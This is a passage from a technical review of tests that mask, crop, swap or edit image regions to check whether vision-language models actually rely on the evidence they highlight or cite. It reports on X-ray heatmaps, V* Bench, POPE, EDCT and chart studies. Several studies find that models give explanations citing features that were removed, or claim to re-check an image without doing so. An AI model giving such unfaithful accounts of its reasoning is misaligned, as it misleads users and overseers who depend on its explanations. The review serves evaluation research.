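| Model | Correlation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| MedGemma-4B | −0.098 | −0.121 to −0.075 |
| MedGemma-4B, five layers fine-tuned | −0.050 | −0.071 to −0.030 |
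| MedGemma-4B, all layers fine-tuned | −0.168 | −0.190 to −0.146 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | −0.117 | −0.130 to −0.104 |
| LLaVA-RAD | +0.137 | +0.117 to +0.156 |

LLaVA-RAD has the only positive correlation, but it barely uses the image. Its answers matched those it gave without an image 99.1% of the time. Covering a patch can still shift its margin slightly, and tiny shifts count as much as large ones in a rank correlation. Ranking the models by correlation alone would therefore put the one that depended least on the X-ray first.

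The safer conclusion from the negative correlations is that attention is a poor guide to which patches matter, not that it reliably points away from the evidence. The negative correlations are small, and on a second dataset, VinDr-CXR, the three versions of MedGemma had correlations of +0.05 to +0.06.

Other heatmap methods did no better. Sadanandan and Behzadan also compared six methods with the size of each shift, ignoring whether the margin rose or fell. Across the MedGemma versions, the correlations were −0.20 to −0.26 for raw attention, −0.21 to −0.28 for integrated gradients and about +0.01 for RISE. The RISE result is odd because RISE also measures importance by covering parts of the picture, so it should roughly agree with the patch test if both work well. The researchers attribute the result to the models barely responding to RISE's random masks. The effects of single patches may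 then be mostly noise too, although noise would pull the other correlations towards zero, not make them negative.

Covering one patch at a time also misses redundant cues, such as an enlarged heart that spans many patches. Because the patches' internal vectors mix information from different patches, a model could get information about the heart by attending to a vector at the edge of the X-ray.

The audit includes two ordinary chest X-ray classifiers, DenseNet121 and ResNet50, to show that its methods can detect a good heatmap. But it reports no correlation with patch importance for either classifier, so we don't know whether a good heatmap would pass that test. It does report an insertion result for DenseNet121, whose heatmaps had an area under the curve of 0.690, compared with 0.666 for a random ranking. The researchers count this advantage of 0.024 as a real effect, and it is unlikely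 to be due to chance (*p* < 0.0001). Yet they describe the effects for the five vision-language models as small because none exceeded 0.024 in either direction. The insertion test therefore gives little reason to think that the classifier's heatmaps are better than those of the vision-language models.

CheXagent, a chest X-ray specialist, doesn't expose the attention weights that the heatmaps require, so the researchers covered the area that a radiologist had marked and, as a control, a random area of the same size. On VinDr-CXR, with a grey fill, covering the marked area lowered the margin by 0.57 more than covering the random area did. With blur, the difference was 0.69. A blurred patch usually resembles a model's training images more than a grey one does, so the strangeness of the fill probably doesn't explain the effect. On PadChest the difference was only 0.04, with an interval from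 −0.03 to 0.10. The researchers suggest that CheXagent suits the way VinDr-CXR's radiologists marked their images. The findings in PadChest might also be easier to infer from the rest of the X-ray. A masking result from one dataset may not hold for the same model on another.

### Small details in large photographs

Zhu, Cheng and Zhao (2026), in *Decompose, Look, and Reason*, got a very different result on V\* Bench, a set of 191 multiple-choice questions about small details in large photographs. They added a small network, the "visual grounder", to Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking. When the model writes a claim that needs checking, the grounder attends to the relevant parts of the image and passes 32 vectors back to the model. The researchers masked the regions that received the most attention and, as a control, the same number of regions chosen at random.

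| Masked regions | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 83.8% |
| Random | 77.7% |
| Most attended | 36.5% |

Masking the attended regions lowered accuracy by 47.3 points, compared with 6.1 for random regions. If the 115 questions about attributes have four options each and the 76 about positions have two, guessing would score about 35%. The attended regions therefore seem to have contained nearly all the information the model needed.

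This is strong evidence that the regions were necessary, but weaker evidence that the heatmap describes this particular model. Most of the questions depend on one or two small objects, so someone who knew nothing about the model could cause a similar drop by masking those objects. Training also rewarded the grounder for matching the attention of a separate vision model. The most informative questions would be those where the grounder attended to something other than the object in the question.

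The V\* result is compatible with the X-ray audit because the two tests used different methods and images. The audit averaged ordinary attention weights over many layers and masked one patch at a time. Zhu, Cheng and Zhao used a network trained to find relevant regions, fed its output into the model, and masked the top regions together, which leaves fewer redundant cues. An enlarged heart also takes up far more of an image than a detail in a V\* photograph.

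### Masking the object in the question

In *Seeing without Looking*, Lan, Walter and colleagues (2026) masked the object named in yes-or-no questions, such as whether a picture contains a baseball glove. They used only pictures that contained the object, located it with detection software, and blacked out either its exact shape or the whole box around it. The table shows how often seven open models answered "yes" on POPE, a standard set of such questions.

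| Model | Intact | Outline blacked out | Box blacked out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 99% | 94% | 84% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 96% | 90% | 74% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 97% | 87% | 71% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 96% | 83% | 59% |
| InternVL3-8B | 97% | 80% | 57% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 93% | 75% | 44% |
| Molmo-7B | 94% | 67% | 46% |

The effect depends heavily on the questions. On another benchmark, MME, blacking out the box lowered Qwen3-VL-8B's rate of "yes" answers from 85% to 41%.

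Looking only at the answers also misses much of the change. Across 149 POPE pictures, the average margin of "yes" over "no" was 4.56 with the intact picture (odds of about 96 to 1 in favour of "yes"), 2.20 with the outline blacked out (9 to 1), 1.14 with the box blacked out (3 to 1) and −0.14 with no picture (roughly even). The researchers masked no control region, so some of the fall may come from the black fill itself.

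Zhang (2026), in *The Visual Insensitivity Gap*, blurred the object instead and compared the model's probabilities for its next token before and after:

sensitivity = Σ *p*(*w*) × log[*p*(*w*) / *q*(*w*)]

where *p*(*w*) is the probability of token *w* with the intact picture and *q*(*w*) is its probability with the blurred one. Zhang counts a result below 0.05 as insensitive. That threshold allows a noticeable change, since a fall in "yes" from 0.90 to 0.80 gives only 0.037. The six models were LLaVA-1.5-7B, LLaVA-NeXT-7B, Idefics3-8B, Qwen3-VL-8B and two sizes of Qwen2.5-VL. Depending on the model and benchmark, 40–97% of cases were insensitive. When Zhang blurred the whole picture for Qwen3-VL-8B, only 6% were.

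Two details make the high figures less impressive. About half of POPE's questions ask about objects that aren't in the picture, yet the detection software failed to return a region for fewer than 3% of them. When the object was absent, the software must usually have marked something else, and blurring that region shouldn't change a correct "no". Some models also malfunctioned. On POPE, Qwen2.5-VL-7B endlessly repeated a meaningless token for 67% of the questions, and Qwen3-VL-8B produced similar output for 28%. Zhang excluded these cases when measuring accuracy but kept them when measuring sensitivity.

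Zhang argues that the models' image encoders register the blur but the language part doesn't use that information. On 83 pictures to which Qwen3-VL-8B was insensitive, a simple classifier could tell blurred pictures from intact ones with 72–79% accuracy from each model's encoder, yet blurring changed the models' most likely next token in only 2–11% of cases. But blurring doesn't necessarily remove the evidence needed to answer. If a bus is still recognisable when blurred, a good model should register the blur and still answer "yes".

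### Reading an unchanged answer

If a model gives the same answer after the cited region is masked, there are three likely explanations. The model may have ignored the image, it may have found enough evidence elsewhere in the image, or the mask may have left some of the region's evidence visible, such as the object's outline. A model that found enough evidence elsewhere might still have used the cited region while it was visible, as in the example with two stop signs.

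Running the model without the picture helps check whether its answers depend on the image. Lan, Walter and colleagues did this with "unknown" as an extra option. On questions where "yes" was correct, five of the seven models never answered "yes" without the picture, while Molmo answered "yes" 1% of the time and Gemma 36%. So for most of these models, a "yes" about a blacked-out object probably depended on something in the remaining picture and not just on the question.

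Comparing the two masks helps distinguish cues left by the object's shape from evidence elsewhere in the image. Qwen3-VL-4B answered "yes" 75% of the time when the mask followed the object's outline and 44% when it covered the whole box. At most about 31 of those 75 percentage points seem to have depended on the object's shape, because the box also hides some of the surroundings. The remaining 44% probably came from the wider scene, such as a baseball field that suggests a glove.

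Zhang's results also suggest that the models found evidence elsewhere in the pictures. In the 20% of POPE cases where Qwen3-VL-8B was least sensitive, it got 10.5% of the questions wrong, whereas a model that ignored the pictures would get about half wrong. The six models tended to be insensitive to the same pictures, with an average rank correlation of 0.40 across benchmarks. Zhang concludes that insensitivity is mainly a property of the pictures. Pictures would produce this pattern if they had plenty of context around the object, or if the object was too large for the blur to hide.

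An answer can also stay the same by coincidence. Zhou, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models*, blurred whole pictures from twelve benchmarks at seven increasing strengths, until object outlines disappeared. They counted an answer as unchanged only if it stayed the same at every strength. By this measure, 32.2% of answers from Qwen2.5-VL-3B, 28.7% from Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 48.1% from LLaVA-v1.6-7B were unchanged. On RePOPE, a relabelled version of POPE, about half of the answers were unchanged, and 93.3% of those were correct. Overall accuracy on RePOPE fell from 92.7% to 56.8%.

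They point out that random "yes" or "no" guesses would match the original answer at all seven strengths only once in 128 times. But a model's answers to similar blurred pictures aren't independent. Suppose a model is accurate on clear pictures and answers "no" whenever it can't detect the object. Blurring everything would leave its original "no" answers unchanged, about half of the total. Most of those would be correct, and its overall accuracy would fall to about 50%. These figures are close to the RePOPE results, although this model would have used the picture for every answer.

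Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that an unchanged answer can be justified when enough evidence remains visible. They also replaced up to 75% of each picture with grey squares, and 48–65% of answers stayed the same throughout.

Their best evidence that a model neglects information comes from pictures with unexpected counts, such as an ostrich with three legs. When Qwen2.5-VL-7B gave the usual count instead of the true one, a classifier applied to its internal activations strongly favoured the true count at some intermediate layer in 62.5% of cases. This is stronger evidence than a classifier detecting blur, because here the classifier recovered the correct answer.

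Open-ended questions make coincidences less likely. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* withheld the pictures from five models and measured the share of questions that at least one of them answered correctly, which was 86.2% for yes-or-no questions, 61.0% for multiple choice and 17.5% for other open-ended questions. But if a model gives the same answer to an open-ended question after masking, it may have inferred that answer from the surroundings.

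### What cropping removes

Chen and colleagues ran the keep-only test on 589 SLAKE questions about organs, abnormalities, positions and sizes in medical images. They cropped each image to the correct box from the dataset. The table shows accuracy on the yes-or-no and one-word questions.

| Model | Full image | Correct crop only | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 84.8% | 66.8% | −18.0 |
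| Gemini 3 Flash | 78.3% | 66.8% | −11.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72.7% | 64.3% | −8.4 |
| GPT-5.1 | 60.9% | 59.9% | −0.9 |

The models also did worse on open-ended questions, by 3.7 to 8.6 points. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the loss of context, which is plausible for many of these questions. A close-up of a kidney may not show which side of the body it is on, and it gives no scale for judging the kidney's size. The model needs evidence from both the kidney and its surroundings, so masking the kidney and showing only the kidney would each remove some of it.

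GPT-5.5 probably relied on the correct region more than GPT-5.1 did, although treating a large loss as evidence against the region would imply the opposite. GPT-5.1 had the lowest accuracy with the full image, so its small loss may only mean that it got little from the image even when it saw all of it.

The experiment doesn't isolate lost context as the cause because, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge, the narrower view or the unfamiliar look of a cropped scan could also lower accuracy. They suggest widening the crop around the correct box and comparing it with a crop of the same size from a random place. The random crop would also show how much the region contributes. If accuracy were 50% with the random crop and 66.8% with the correct one, the region would clearly carry useful information, even though accuracy is lower than with the full image.

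Adding a crop while keeping the full picture avoids the loss of context. *Look Where It Counts* (2026) tried this on V\* Bench, using crops that raised the model's confidence in its answer. Accuracy rose from about 70% to 85%, while adding a random or central crop left it at about 71%. The useful crops must have supplied information that the model hadn't extracted from the full picture, but this doesn't show what the model relied on before it received them.

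### Tests of newer models

Most of these masking results come from open models with 3 to 32 billion parameters, partly because heatmaps and margins require access to a model's internal values. Cropping requires only the model's answers, so Chen and colleagues could test commercial models. As of early December 2026, no published test seems to have masked a highlighted or cited region for GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 or Gemini 4.

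The closest results don't test whether a model relied on the regions it highlights or cites. In *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026), GPT-6 Astra scored 53.6% on 522 visual reasoning tasks and 6.6% with the images and other media removed. The model clearly used the media, but the experiment doesn't show which parts it used. *BOP-Refer* (2026) asks GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 to draw boxes around named objects, which tests only whether the models can locate the objects.

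*Fine-MFA* (2026) comes closer with OpenAI's Sol model, although it masks whole images. Sol reads the record of a software agent's failed task, including screenshots, and has to identify the main cause and the stage where the task went wrong. The researchers hid the images that annotators had cited as evidence, along with exact duplicates. For tasks on graphical interfaces, they also hid nearby screenshots that established the same fact, which removes much of the redundancy that weakens other masking tests. The table covers 145 records that required evidence from both text and images.

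| Images available | Correct stage | Correct cause |
|---|---|---|
| All | 53.10% | 36.55% |
| All except the cited evidence | 52.41% | 29.66% |
| None | 48.28% | 28.97% |

Sol identified ten fewer causes correctly when the cited images were hidden, and eleven fewer when every image was hidden. Nearly all the help Sol got from images in finding the cause therefore came from the cited ones. For the stage, Sol gave one fewer correct answer with the cited images hidden and seven fewer with every image hidden, so it seems to have used other images there, or found the same information in them. These numbers are small, and no control hid an equal number of uncited images. The annotators also chose the evidence, so the result doesn't show whether Sol would have cited the images it needed.

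## Replacing cited evidence with different evidence

A tester can replace the evidence a model cites with evidence for another answer, instead of removing it. If a model's answer is that a banana is yellow, the tester can edit the photograph to make the banana blue and ask again. No part of the picture is blank, and the tester can predict the new answer, "blue".

Predicting the new answer makes a change of answer easier to interpret. Covering the banana with a black square might change the answer to "black", "brown" or "I can't tell", and any of these could be a response to the square. Confusion is much less likely to produce the predicted answer, "blue". Removing evidence by inpainting also gives a realistic picture, but there is usually no prediction of which answer should replace the old one.

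Even when the prediction is correct, the model may not have relied on the cited region in the original picture. Suppose a model answers "yellow" by default unless the colour is surprising. It will answer "blue" for the blue banana, and the tester may conclude that it also relied on the colour of the yellow one. Masking the yellow banana would correct this mistake, because the model would still answer "yellow". It is worth running both tests, because substitution shows that an answer can respond to what is in a region, while masking tests whether the original answer needed that region.

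### Swapped crops

When a model can zoom in on an image, a simple way to replace its evidence is to return a different crop from the one it requested. Liu and colleagues did this in October 2025 with DeepEyes and Pixel-Reasoner, two open models that use a zoom tool. They randomly moved and resized each requested box until it barely overlapped the original, then gave the model the new crop. In a separate run, they left the crops unchanged and had GPT-4o insert one mistake into the model's written reasoning, pointing to a wrong option.

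The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, on V\* Bench and HR-Bench 4K, another set of questions about details in large pictures. It includes only responses in which the model used the tool.

| Model and benchmark | Original accuracy | Crop swapped | Text corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes, V\* | 89.00% | −1.05 | −13.09 |
| Pixel-Reasoner, V\* | 87.43% | −1.64 | −8.20 |
| DeepEyes, HR-Bench 4K | 76.25% | −0.75 | −13.25 |
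| Pixel-Reasoner, HR-Bench 4K | 76.06% | −0.14 | −4.51 |

The changes from corrupted text were all statistically significant, but none of the changes from swapped crops were. Few answers changed in opposite directions and cancelled out in the average when crops were swapped. On V\*, the reported changes and significance levels imply that only 6 of DeepEyes's 191 answers and 5 of Pixel-Reasoner's 183 switched between right and wrong. Replacing the crops with random noise, or masking the relevant object inside them, had similarly small effects.

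Liu and colleagues' results show that the models rarely needed the correct crop. The full picture stays in view throughout, which can make the crop redundant, so the models could still have relied on the picture, and even on the crop when it was correct. The paper's conclusion that the models largely ignore the visual evidence in their reasoning is therefore too broad.

Many of the original crops were also uninformative. Given only the crops, GPT-4o could answer the question in 59% of DeepEyes's cases on V\* and 41% of Pixel-Reasoner's. Swapping one uninformative crop for another should change little. Such crops still don't work as explanations, because a crop that doesn't contain the evidence can't show where the model found it.

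The comparison with text is uneven because the inserted mistake supports a wrong option, while the swapped crop only lacks evidence for the right one. A crop edited to turn a blue glove red would be a closer visual equivalent. As with other frozen text, the fixed reasoning can also reveal what the real crop showed if the model wrote part of that reasoning after receiving the crop.

Training can make a model's answers depend more on its crops. Liu and colleagues trained a model with a reward for choosing small crops that were enough for a second model to answer the question. On V\*, the trained model's crops were sufficient in 76% of cases, and swapping them lowered accuracy by a statistically significant 3.66 points. On HR-Bench 4K, swapping them lowered accuracy by only 0.63 points, which was not significant.

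### Visual Evidence Gain

Counting right and wrong answers misses smaller changes in the model's confidence. Wang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Visual Tool-Use*, measure these changes for each crop. In multiple-choice questions, they interrupt the model, add the marker that opens its final answer and read off the probability of each option. Let

*g* = *p*(right option) − *p*(strongest wrong option)

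They measure *g* before the model calls the tool, after the call returns the real crop, and after the same call returns a crop of equal size from elsewhere in the picture. The last value is an average over three random crops. The Visual Evidence Gain is

VEG = (*g*_real − *g*_before) − (*g*_swapped − *g*_before) = *g*_real − *g*_swapped

Suppose that before the call the model gives the right option 0.50 and the strongest wrong one 0.30, so *g* is 0.20. With the real crop the probabilities are 0.85 and 0.10, and *g* rises by 0.55 to 0.75. With the swapped crop they are 0.60 and 0.25, and *g* rises by 0.15 to 0.35. Since 0.15 of the real crop's apparent benefit also occurs with an irrelevant crop, the VEG is the remaining 0.40.

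Subtracting the effect of a swapped crop makes a large difference for some models. The table gives the averages on V\* and the share of calls whose VEG was within 0.01 of zero. The last column gives the share of saturated calls, meaning those where *g* was already above 0.95 before the call.

| Model | Rise in *g*, real crop | Rise in *g*, swapped crop | VEG | VEG near zero | Saturated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
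| DeepEyes | 0.412 | 0.359 | 0.053 | 81% | 37% |
| Mini-o3 | 0.113 | 0.051 | 0.063 | 29% | 21% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.200 | 0.001 | 0.198 | 56% | 64% |

DeepEyes became much more confident in the right answer after a tool call, but its confidence rose nearly as much when the crop was irrelevant. This may be because DeepEyes normally calls the tool before answering, while the first measurement makes it answer before the call. Subtracting the rise seen with the irrelevant crop removes this effect, because that crop comes after the same call.

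Saturation explains many of the values near zero. If the model already gives the right option a probability of 0.97 and the strongest wrong one 0.01, *g* is 0.96 and can rise by at most 0.04. Even a perfect crop will then have a small VEG, unless the swapped crop lowers the model's confidence. Qwen3-VL-8B's average VEG was about zero for saturated calls and 0.55 for the rest.

A fairer comparison uses only the first call in each response and excludes saturated calls. The share near zero is then 73.5% for DeepEyes, 16.7% for Mini-o3 and 10.7% for Qwen3-VL-8B. The last figure rests on only 56 calls, but it suggests that Qwen3-VL-8B, unlike DeepEyes, usually responds to its first crop when its answer isn't already near-certain.

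For this reason, Wang and colleagues' label "calling without looking" is misleading for some models. They apply it to a response if *g* was above 0.95 before the first call, or if no crop had a VEG of at least 0.01. The label covers 71% of Qwen3-VL-8B's responses on V\*, although many of those calls had little left to gain. It also covers responses whose only crop moved the model strongly towards a wrong answer, even though that crop clearly affected the model.

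The sign of VEG shows whether a crop helped, and its size shows how much the crop mattered. When Qwen3-VL-8B's final answer was wrong, its average VEG was −0.20, so the real crops tended to mislead it. This is evidence of reliance, just as a VEG of +0.20 would be. Positive and negative values cancel when averaged, so a tester interested in reliance should also report the average absolute value.

VEG may miss delayed effects because it is measured right after the crop, before the model has written anything about it. A model might, for example, need to describe a small sign before it can use the text on the sign. Wang and colleagues present VEG as a local estimate for this reason. Like the answer margins in masking tests, VEG also requires access to the model's internal values.

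### When every crop is wrong

In another experiment, Wang and colleagues swapped every crop and let the model continue reasoning from the replacements. The model therefore could not read a description of the real crop in its earlier reasoning, as it can when the text is fixed. The table shows accuracy on V\*.

| Model | No tool | Real crops | All crops swapped | All swapped, answer forced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
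| DeepEyes | 83.3% | 83.3% | 83.8% | – |
| Mini-o3 | 82.3% | 87.8% | 23.6% | 36.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 84.2% | 91.1% | 30.4% | 73.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 82.0% | 86.4% | 38.2% | 69.6% |

Mini-o3's accuracy fell by 64.2 points, but this is weaker evidence that it relied on its crops than the size of the drop suggests. Mini-o3 often detected that a crop was wrong and requested another. Its average number of calls rose from 2.1 to 9.1, and 84.8% of its responses reached the limit of 12 calls. Responses that reached the limit without an answer counted as wrong.

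To correct for this, the last column shows results when the model is told to answer once it reaches the limit. This recovers 13.0 of the 64.2 points Mini-o3 lost and 42.6 of the 60.7 points Qwen3-VL-8B lost. Wang and colleagues interpret the remaining drop as evidence that the models lost useful visual information, but acknowledge that other reactions may contribute.

The results without the tool suggest that lost information explains only a small part of the remaining drop. Mini-o3 scored 82.3% with no crops, so losing good crops should lower its accuracy by about 5.5 points. With swapped crops and forced answers, it scored 51.2 points below its usual accuracy, which is close to guessing. Most of that drop probably came from a long run of wrong crops confusing the model. The comparison is rough because the run without the tool used different instructions, but that difference is unlikely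 to explain such a large gap.

A realistic replacement can also disrupt a model more than an obvious one. Qwen3-VL-8B scored 61.8% with black crops, about twice its accuracy with swapped crops. In one example, it treated the black crop as a technical fault and answered from the full image. A natural-looking crop avoids off-distribution content within the crop, but it makes the conversation strange because the tool keeps returning the wrong region.

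In both studies, swapping DeepEyes's crops barely affected its accuracy on V\*, although Liu and colleagues kept its text fixed and Wang and colleagues let it continue. Its accuracy was also the same with and without the tool. In one example, the researchers replaced a close-up of a glove with random noise, and DeepEyes still wrote that the glove looked like rubber. This is good evidence that DeepEyes's crops contribute little to its answers on this benchmark.

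### Swapping the whole picture

Swapping a crop leaves the full picture available to the model. *Are VLMs Seeing or Just Saying?* (Shi, Yang and colleagues, 2026) instead swaps the full picture, using 800 pairs of similar pictures for which the same question has different answers. The model first reasons about one picture. The researchers then add a sentence such as "Wait, let me check the image again" to its reasoning, switch to the other picture and let the model continue.

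Qwen3-VL-235B-Thinking answered 88.8% of the questions correctly when it was given only the second picture, but only 34.1% when the researchers switched to that picture partway through its reasoning. When they instead asked it to look again in a separate user message, it scored 85.4%. So the model could interpret the second picture with its old reasoning still in context, but usually didn't while continuing that reasoning.

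This means that a model's statement that it is checking the picture again is poor evidence that it does so. The first picture may still have influenced the answer, because the model wrote its reasoning with that picture as input. As a control, Shi and colleagues gave the models each picture separately. Accuracy on the two sets differed by at most 6.3 points, so the second pictures were not much harder to interpret than the first.

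### Editing the evidence a model cites

A random crop from elsewhere rarely supports a particular alternative answer, but an image editor can create evidence that does, using the model's own explanation to choose what to change. Ding and colleagues call this Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing (EDCT). In the September 2026 version, which includes an example with a racket, the test works as follows.

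1. Ask the model a question about the picture, then ask for its reasons. It says that its answer is based on the racket's strings.
2. Have a language model extract the cited feature and write an editing instruction, here to replace the strings with a solid surface like a paddle's.
3. Have an image editor make the change and leave everything else alone.
4. Use detection software to locate the object, and check where the pixels changed. More than 10% of the marked area must have changed, and less than 30% of the rest. If the edit fails, try once more, then discard it.
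5. Ask the original question about the edited picture, and ask for reasons again.
6. Have a language model score the new answer and the new explanation, giving each 1 if it fits the edited picture and 0 if it doesn't. Multiply the two scores.

In the racket example, the model kept its answer and still mentioned the strings, so it failed. If it had given the right new answer but still cited strings, it would have scored 1 for the answer and 0 for the explanation, giving a product of 0. EDCT edits up to two cited features and averages the products. The editor makes the second change on top of the first, which helps when either feature alone would have been enough for the answer.

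Ding and colleagues used 300 image-question pairs covering everyday scenes, driving and the 3D positions of objects. The table gives the average scores.

| Model | New answer fits, after one edit | New explanation fits, after one edit | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma3-27B | 0.62 | 0.46 | 0.44 |
| Pixtral-12B | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.47 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B | 0.65 | 0.51 | 0.47 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.62 | 0.55 | 0.51 |
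| GLM-4.6V-106B | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.57 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.60 |

Every model gave fitting answers more often than fitting explanations, so in some cases a model must have given an acceptable answer while citing something that was no longer there.

EDCT's automated scores agree well with human scores. Two people scored the same 100 edits for Gemini 2.5 Flash and agreed on 88. EDCT's scores matched one person's on 86 of those 100 edits and the other's on 99 of 112. When the two people agreed, EDCT's score matched theirs in 83 of 88 cases. People also agreed with the automatic check of the edits about 90% and 95% of the time, although the limits in step 4 look loose, allowing nearly a third of the background to change.

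The choice of judge affects the score more than the choice of image editor. Replacing Qwen3-235B with GPT-5.2 as the judge lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash's score from 0.61 to 0.53 with one editor and from 0.60 to 0.54 with another, while changing the editor moved it by 0.01. The judging model also extracted the features and wrote the editing instructions, so some of the shift may come from different edits. The 0.08 shift is half the gap between the best and worst models in the table, so small differences between models ranked next to each other mean very little.

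The shift was larger in an earlier version of the test. Ding, Vasa and Ramadwar (2025), in *Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing for Faithfulness in Vision-Language Model Explanations*, gave Gemini 2.5 Flash a score of 0.674 with Gemini 2.5 Pro as judge and 0.555 with Qwen3-235B. That drop of 0.119 is slightly larger than the model's 0.115 lead over the next best model. The earlier version was also stricter because the model's output had to change when a feature it cited as decisive was altered.

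### Failing and passing an edit test

A model can fail EDCT because it didn't detect the edit. One of the paper's examples replaces an oval rugby ball with a round football. The tested model still answers "rugby" and describes the ball as oval. It may have inferred the sport from the rest of the scene and then described the ball used in that sport. Or it may have used the ball in the image but misjudged its shape. In the second case, the answer could depend entirely on the ball, and the explanation could accurately describe how the model reached its wrong answer.

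Some of the paper's other results suggest that perception matters. In 48 driving scenes, Ding and colleagues changed the number of wheel axles on a vehicle and asked Qwen3-VL-8B directly how many there were. Its accuracy was 69.0% on the original pictures and 34.5% on the edited ones. All six models also did worst on the questions about three-dimensional positions, which are hard to answer whether or not a model's explanations are faithful. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.43 on these questions and Gemma3-27B scored 0.22.

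A tester could check whether the model perceived the edit by asking about the edited feature directly in a fresh conversation. If the model says there that the ball is round, but in the test answered "rugby" because the ball is oval, misperception is an unlikely explanation. If it says again that the ball is oval, the test has probably found an error of perception. Shi and colleagues' separate runs with each picture have a similar purpose. Without such a check, a score of 0.60 doesn't show that 40% of the explanations were unfaithful.

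Passing is also weak evidence that the model relied on what it cited. The model that cited a car's headlights, tyres and windshield might have answered "car" because of the road and listed the parts afterwards. It would still pass if it left the headlights off its list after an edit removed them. In EDCT the model gives its explanation after its answer, so the procedure does not rule this out.

An answer that changes as predicted is better evidence. Suppose a model calls a cat a domestic shorthair because of its coat. When the editor gives the cat a Siamese coat, the model answers "Siamese", so the coat can affect its answer. But as with the yellow banana, "domestic shorthair" could be the model's default for any cat without distinctive markings, in which case the original coat mattered only because it wasn't unusual.

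It would help to report passes with a changed answer separately from passes with an unchanged one. It would also help to include a matched control, in which the tester makes an equally large edit to something the model didn't cite, such as the racket's handle. If such edits changed the answer just as often, there would be little reason to think the model had cited the important features.

### Drawing the picture again

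Image editors sometimes change more than the tester wants, and no automatic check catches every mistake. If a picture was generated from data or a three-dimensional model, the tester can instead change the source and draw the picture again. The software draws whatever belongs behind a removed object, so there is no hole to fill.

A candlestick chart shows how the price of a share or other asset moved. Each candle shows the opening, highest, lowest and closing price for one period, and bars underneath often show trading volume. In *Martingale Doppelgänger-Eval*, Wang (2026) asked seven vision-language models how likely the price was to rise and which regions of the chart supported their answers.

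One pattern in the study is a breakout, in which the price moves above its recent range while trading is heavy. Traders who use such charts treat this as a sign of further rises. To weaken this signal, Wang lowers the last closing price back into the range and shortens the last volume bar, but leaves the earlier candles unchanged.

For the region citations, Wang edits the evidence that the model cited and, as a control, a similar-looking part of the chart that should be irrelevant. The two edits move the drawn shapes by the same amount. If *f* is the model's probability of a rise, the score is

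|*f*(original) − *f*(cited evidence edited)| − |*f*(original) − *f*(control edited)|

Suppose the probability falls from 0.70 to 0.55 when the cited evidence changes, and to 0.60 when the control changes. The score is 0.15 − 0.10 = 0.05.

The seven models scored between −0.018 and 0.014, so editing the evidence they cited had about as much effect as editing the control. The lowest score was for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open model, where the control edits had slightly more effect. Wang used 2,000 pairs of edits for the three open models and could detect an average effect as small as about 0.004. For the four commercial models, including GPT-5.3, Wang used only 300 pairs and could detect an average effect no smaller than about 0.011, so a small positive effect remains possible for them.

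A score near zero can mean that both edits mattered equally or that neither mattered. A second experiment suggests that neither mattered to the open models. When Wang changed the pattern in a chart, these models gave exactly the same probability in 86–96% of pairs. All seven models gave higher probabilities when the past trend was upwards, even in charts where the trend carried no information about what came next. They were probably responding to the overall slope, which small local edits barely change.

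The commercial models responded to the patterns more often, but usually in the opposite direction from the trading rule. Wang reasonably counts this as a failure to understand the pattern, but the models did use the evidence, since the edited candles changed their answers. A model trained for the task scored 0.91 on the same pairs, where chance is 0.5, so the edits were visible and a model could learn the rule.

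### FunnyBirds and the loss of realism

Drawn pictures also let researchers train a classifier on the same kinds of alteration they will use to test it. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2023), in *FunnyBirds*, designed 50 species of cartoon bird, each with its own combination of beak, eyes, wings, feet and tail. They can redraw any bird without its beak, leaving the body and background intact. The training pictures include birds with missing parts, so a bird without a beak is not off-distribution for these classifiers.

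When a missing part makes the species ambiguous, the researchers label every species that fits the remaining parts as equally correct during training. To test a heatmap, they compare its total score for each part with the effect of removing that part. They later made a similar comparison with patches of photographs.

Removing one part at a time can miss redundant cues. Hesse and colleagues acknowledge that this test treats the classifier as if it handled each part separately. But because they designed the bird species, they know which sets of parts are enough to identify each one. A classifier that is nearly always right must use at least one of these sets, so they check how well the parts a heatmap marks as important cover one of them. Nobody could confidently list such sets for photographs of real birds.

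The drawback is that these pictures are less realistic than photographs. Hesse and colleagues tried photographic backgrounds and textured parts, and their results hardly changed. Even so, a heatmap method that works on a classifier trained on cartoon birds may not work on one trained on photographs, because that classifier can use feathers, habitat and many other cues. Testers also usually can't retrain an existing vision-language model on birds without beaks, so these pictures could again be off-distribution for such a model.

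Charts lose less by being artificial, because software draws real charts too. But a simple classifier could usually tell Wang's charts with added patterns from ordinary ones, so the models might have been responding to signs of artificial data. Giving more weight to the natural-looking charts didn't improve the models' results much, which makes that explanation less likely but doesn't rule out signs that the classifier had no data on.

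A tester who has the source of a chart, screenshot or typed document should normally edit the source instead of the picture. An ordinary photograph has no such source, so the tester has to use an image editor and check what it changed.
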